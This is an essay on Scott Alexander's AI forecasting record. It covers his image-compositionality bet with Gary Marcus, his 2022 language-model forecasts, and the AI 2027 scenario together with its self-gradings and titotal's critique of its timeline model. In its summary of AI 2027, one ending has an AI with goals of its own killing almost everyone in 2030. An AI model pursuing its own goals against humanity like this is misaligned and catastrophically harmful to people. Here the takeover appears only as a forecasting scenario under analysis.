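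Vitor was essentially right. Google's PaLM, among the largest dense language models of mid-2022, had 540 billion parameters. That was about three times as many as GPT-3, while the forecast required about 570 times as many. Even if the 10-trillion-parameter models count, the forecast was ten times too high.

This was a large error in the fast direction, but it concerned the size of models, not their ability. In March 2022 DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that a smaller network trained on more text could beat networks several times its size, and developers shifted their spending accordingly. Alexander mentioned Chinchilla in his reply as a reason parameter growth might slow. Kimi K2, one of the largest open models of 2025, had about one trillion parameters and was far more capable than anything available in 2022.

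### Does winning the bet show that compositionality is solved?

Marcus thought from the start that the bet proved little. After Alexander's premature claim, Marcus (2022) objected in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that five prompts were too few, that ten tries at each was generous, and that Alexander had tested several models and celebrated the best. He preferred Winoground, a benchmark of 1,600 items that asks a model to match two pictures to two captions with the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. Humans scored about 90%, and none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance. But matching captions to pictures is not quite the same as drawing pictures from captions. Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence", and agreed that Marcus had a point about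 how sure anyone could be after five examples.

By July 2025 the statistical complaints mattered less, since GPT-4o had got all five prompts right on the first try. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but objected that the prompts had been public for three years, so the model might have trained on them. He also objected that Alexander had written of AI "mastering" image compositionality, when success on some prompts does not show a general ability.

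Training data is a reasonable worry but probably doesn't explain the result. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could handle a similar new prompt, in which a scientist at a nightclub holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. A reader of Astral Codex Ten got a good picture of a horse riding a cowboy, a reversal that Marcus had used in 2022 to show what image models could not do. Still, Alexander should have checked this himself. When he retested Marcus's language questions in 2022, he also tried a similar new question each time, to make sure that OpenAI had not just added the answers. His 2025 post doesn't test a new prompt of the same difficulty.

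Marcus was right that GPT-4o had not mastered complex prompts. He asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right, for a picture of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key.

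Marcus and Alexander disagree most about what such failures mean. Marcus takes them as evidence that the model lacks something humans have. Alexander still thinks, as he did about GPT-2, that humans match patterns too, and that people call it "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as the ones humans can match. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), he described putting Marcus's questions for GPT-3 to a five-year-old. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. If such mistakes prove that GPT-3 has no model of the world, the child seems to lack one too. Alexander also noted that the human brain is enormously powerful and still struggles to multiply three-digit numbers. But he described himself as "close to 50-50" on whether more scale would be enough to produce world-modelling. Marcus answered that human lapses were the wrong standard, because AGI should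 do better than humans where humans are weak.

Alexander's explanation for the fox picture was easier to test. He compared GPT-4o to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and he expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, works somewhat like this. It reasons about the prompt and makes trial images before the final one. The best image models of 2026 can handle scenes with as many parts as the fox picture, so he seems to have been right about what earlier models lacked.

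This is weaker support for his original view that size alone would be enough. GPT-4o was not just a bigger DALL-E 2, because OpenAI had built image generation into a language model, and planning was a further addition. But none of this required the entirely new kind of AI that the sceptics had in mind. His first guess, that a better language model would solve most of the problem, also looks good.

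Marcus predicted that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. In his 2023 list, Alexander gave a 30% chance to a similar claim about language models. Neither forecast has reached its deadline.

### The June 2022 forecasts about language models

Alexander refused one bet with Marcus, who had offered to find plenty of reasoning errors in GPT-4 within a day of its release. Alexander agreed that Marcus would find them, and instead published five forecasts of his own. Marcus responded in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022).

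| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's admission | 97% | Agreed | Happened |
| Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague | Probably happened |
| The first AGI descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague | Open |
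| The same, with no shift to adding symbolic reasoning by hand | 66% | 20% | Open |
| The same, with no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% | Open |

Marcus has come close enough to making the admission that the first forecast predicted. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), he conceded that his best-known essay on the limits of deep learning had not anticipated how well Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, might work. Whether the second forecast came true depends on what counts as embarrassing. Alexander's example was a model that could beat a ten-year-old at questions like Marcus's. The models of 2026 can do that three years before the deadline, so his 66% was, if anything, too cautious.

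The other three forecasts are about how AGI will come and have no deadline. Marcus accepted the last two as bets. In a passage archived in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, Alexander noted their different odds and said he would end the exchange there.

The last forecast will be the hardest to settle. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists this among the main steps in AI's development. Marcus could fairly call it a paradigm shift. But Alexander's test was whether the gap between the first AGI and the AI of 2022 would be much larger than the gap between the AI of 2022 and that of 2015, and the field had moved from small, specialised networks to GPT-3 in those seven years.

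## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the fastest forecast with Alexander's name on it, although he thought at the time that it was probably too fast. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are unreliable in 2025 but by early 2026 code well enough to speed up its work on better algorithms by 50%. China steals the company's best model in early 2027. Over that year AI takes over the research, each version helps build a better one, and by about the end of 2027 AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In one, the US keeps racing China, and AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and humans stay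 in control.

### How much of the forecast is Alexander's

Alexander joined the AI 2027 project as a part-time volunteer in October 2024. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he "can't take credit for the forecast itself". According to the scenario's credits, he rewrote the other authors' material and "the fun parts of the story are his". In *50*, a 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland said that Alexander had spent substantially less time on the project than anyone else, but was probably a large part of its success because he made several drafts, including the last, much more engaging.

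The overall vision of AI 2027 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander trusted him partly because a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had described the next five years of AI surprisingly well, though Alexander acknowledged that one good scenario might be luck. He listed three errors in it. Kokotajlo had expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come, and he had predicted two events too late. He put US limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and AI's first win over humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

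Alexander asked whether the AI 2027 team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no". His own median was later, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that AI moves at least that quickly. If he meant this as a probability of superintelligence by early 2028, his Brier score on that forecast will be 0.04 if the scenario fails and 0.64 if it comes true. The scenario's failure would therefore be very weak evidence against his forecasting.

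A few days later, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander was sceptical that superintelligent AI could convert the economy to automated factories in a year, when American industry had needed about three years to convert to war production in the 1940s. But he said that working on the scenario had moved him toward the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI gets from roughly human level to superintelligence in about a year just by finding better algorithms, before anyone has time to build many more chips. The scenario depends on this idea. By June 2026 his median estimate for a similar step was four years.

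The same post has two smaller forecasts that are easier to check. Alexander expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did, which fits events so far. He also wrote that the leading companies were a year or two ahead of the best open-source models and that this would not change. By August 2026, one index put Chinese models, which include the best open ones, only about four months behind. The AI Futures Project thought the real gap was larger, but a year or two still looks too long. If so, open models improved faster than Alexander expected.

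The scenario should count as part of Alexander's record, since he wrote "we think" and "we predict" throughout and went on a podcast in the hope that his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. But it would be unfair to grade him as though he had predicted superintelligence in 2027. The fairest test is probably the part that covers 2025 and 2026, which the authors considered much better grounded than the rest. Alexander's specific doubts were about the later part.

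### The modal year and the medians

When the authors began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median year for AGI. By publication his median had moved to 2028. They kept the original date because 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely and because, as Alexander put it, "it would be annoying to change".

When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year (the mode) usually comes before the median. Suppose someone gives 10% to AGI in 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Publishing a story set in 2027 is therefore consistent with expecting AGI to arrive later, although a title with the year in it was bound to mislead people.

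In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared its old modal year with its new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

### The February 2026 grading

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment of the scenario's forecasts for 2025. For each measure, it estimates a pace, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. The overall estimate is about 0.65.

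| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of coding time horizons | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's head start | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real problems in Python software, was clearly too high. The best score was already 72% at the time of the forecast, and it rose only about a fifth as much as AI 2027 predicted.

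AI 2027's forecast of time horizons has two grades because the published graph contained a mistake. The length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the actual model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the public forecast, since people saw the graph, while the 1.04 figure is more useful for guessing how close the world is to the scenario's path.

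The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject gives 0.58 to 0.66. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them are about computing power, which the authors thought was too many. They chose to group by subject, which gives the less favorable result. That is some reassurance, since they did the grading themselves.

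A more serious problem is that the average gives equal weight to predictions that differ greatly in their importance to the scenario. Revenue and data centres could grow on schedule for years without an intelligence explosion. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the authors gave themselves a pace of only 0.17. Most of the shortfall came from the starting point. A randomized trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, and the authors now thought AI had helped less at the start of the scenario than they had assumed. From that lower base, the speed-up had grown about as fast as predicted. It has grown a lot since. In April 2026, staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People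 tend to overestimate this kind of help, but it would be odd if that tendency had grown so quickly.

The authors also judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on pace. That judgment deserves less weight because, as they admitted, some of them described things that were already true in April 2025, such as companies writing documents on how their models should behave.

### The August 2026 regrading

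In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate from 0.65 to between 0.7 and 0.9. By then, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and their valuations had roughly caught up with it. But the authors had also dropped outdated predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and with them the bad result on SWE-bench, so some of the rise reflects a change in what they counted.

They found two clear misses. In the scenario's mid-2026, China's government nationalizes AI research, pools the best researchers and most new chips under one company, and starts a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. Nothing like this seems to have happened, although the scenario was about right that China's best models would be some six months behind. The other miss, which they called their biggest error, was public attention. They had predicted that more Americans would name technology as the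 country's most important problem, but the number hardly moved. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought they had picked a poor measure, because people around them were obviously talking about AI more. A reader replied that people who work on AI can't reliably judge public attention from their own impressions, which seems right. Still, public inattention doesn't slow AI progress, so this miss is weak evidence about the pace of the technology.

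The AI Futures Project had not published a later grading by late November 2026. Companies have released several stronger models since August, so the estimate may already be out of date. The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 can soon be checked too. It predicted that the leading company would by then have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion, and that AI would be making progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast.

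### How other forecasters did

The authors' scores are more informative when compared with those of other people who made predictions for the same year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
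| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters made two of the same mistakes as AI 2027, on SWE-bench and on public concern. They did much worse on revenue, expecting about half of what the companies earned, while AI 2027's forecast for OpenAI was only slightly too low. They also underestimated AI on hacking and computer use. Because many people made the same error on SWE-bench, in a year when AI more often beat expectations, that miss is not good evidence that the AI 2027 team leaned toward fast progress in general.

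The survey is not a neutral baseline, though. Most respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a group Lifland co-founded, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The AI Futures Project also collaborated on the review. A more sceptical group might have forecast SWE-bench and public concern more accurately, but its revenue forecast would probably have been even further off. Respondents who expected AI to reach that level by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

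*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review that MIRI published in April 2025, before any results were in, called it "very wrong" to put one company three or more months ahead of its rivals. The authors have since agreed in their own grading of the scenario. The lead matters to the plot because it gives OpenBrain time to slow down in the hopeful ending.

### From a pace to a date

The fast part of the scenario begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If events move at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in December 2027. At 0.75 times the pace, it would begin after 28 months, in August 2027.

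| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | May 2029 |

At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, the world of December 2026 would be where the scenario was in July 2026. These dates are very early for a forecast that is said to be running late. They are also much earlier than Alexander's June 2026 median of 2034 for AGI, which implies that he doesn't expect this pace to hold.

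AI progress may well slow, because companies have been multiplying their spending on computing power and hiring quickly, and the authors expect both to slow. When they included this slowdown in a newer model in February, the projected takeoff at 0.65 times the scenario's pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The change in method after 2026 worries me less as arithmetic than as logic, a sceptic might say, but the point is simple enough.

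AI 2027 bases its events for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends, while its events for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. The fact that progress has run at three quarters of the predicted speed for two years is little evidence about whether that feedback will happen or how strong it will be. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster.

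### The lead authors' changing dates

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Full coding automation here means an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, which is a stricter definition than Alexander's.

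| Median as of | Coding automated: Kokotajlo | Coding automated: Lifland | AGI: Kokotajlo | AGI: Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (slightly harder milestone) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland's dates moved later, partly because of corrections to the team's model and partly because of METR's trial with programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the dates then moved earlier. New models had kept time horizons growing quickly, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also decided that AI would need a time horizon of only one year, instead of three, to automate coding, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6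 had impressed him. The same kind of revision had bothered Alexander when Cotra made it in 2022. In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again.

Alexander's median is later than either of theirs, even though his definition of AGI is less demanding. He is one of the members of the AI 2027 team who expect slower progress.

### The case against the timeline model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal took apart the model behind the 2027 date. The model extends METR's time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder, which does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The authors gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. As titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*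 (2025) points out, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, no matter how short it is at first. When a Reddit user set the simulation's starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it still gave a median of 2035 for superhuman coders.

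A curve can be absurd in the long run and still be a decent approximation for a few years, so titotal also looked for evidence for this one and found little. METR had only 11 data points, and he fitted two different accelerating curves to them almost equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. The model gave another 40% or so probability to a curve labelled exponential, but that curve accelerated too, because the model included a separate assumption that AI would speed up research.

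He also found that the team's best-known graph did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea. Alexander had shared a version on Astral Codex Ten as "AI 2027's prediction" and shown new AI results landing near the line, though he had called this weak evidence. The evidence was weaker than he thought. Like his early claim to have won the image bet, the mistake made fast progress look better supported than it was.

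Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologized for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they maintained that forecasters have to use judgement where data are missing, that nobody had published a better model, and that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the criticisms would not move their median much, then edited this to say that they might. His revised model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, with a 25% to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but argued that in places he demanded too close a match with past data.

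Titotal was right that the model gave little independent support for 2027, because it mostly put the authors' judgement into code. That judgement has held up better than the code, since time horizons grew through 2025 about as fast as a superhuman coder in March 2027 would require. The accelerating curve is still in doubt. It implies a doubling time of 3.3 months after three doublings, or about a year, while the authors' own estimates in April 2026 were 4 and 4.5 months.
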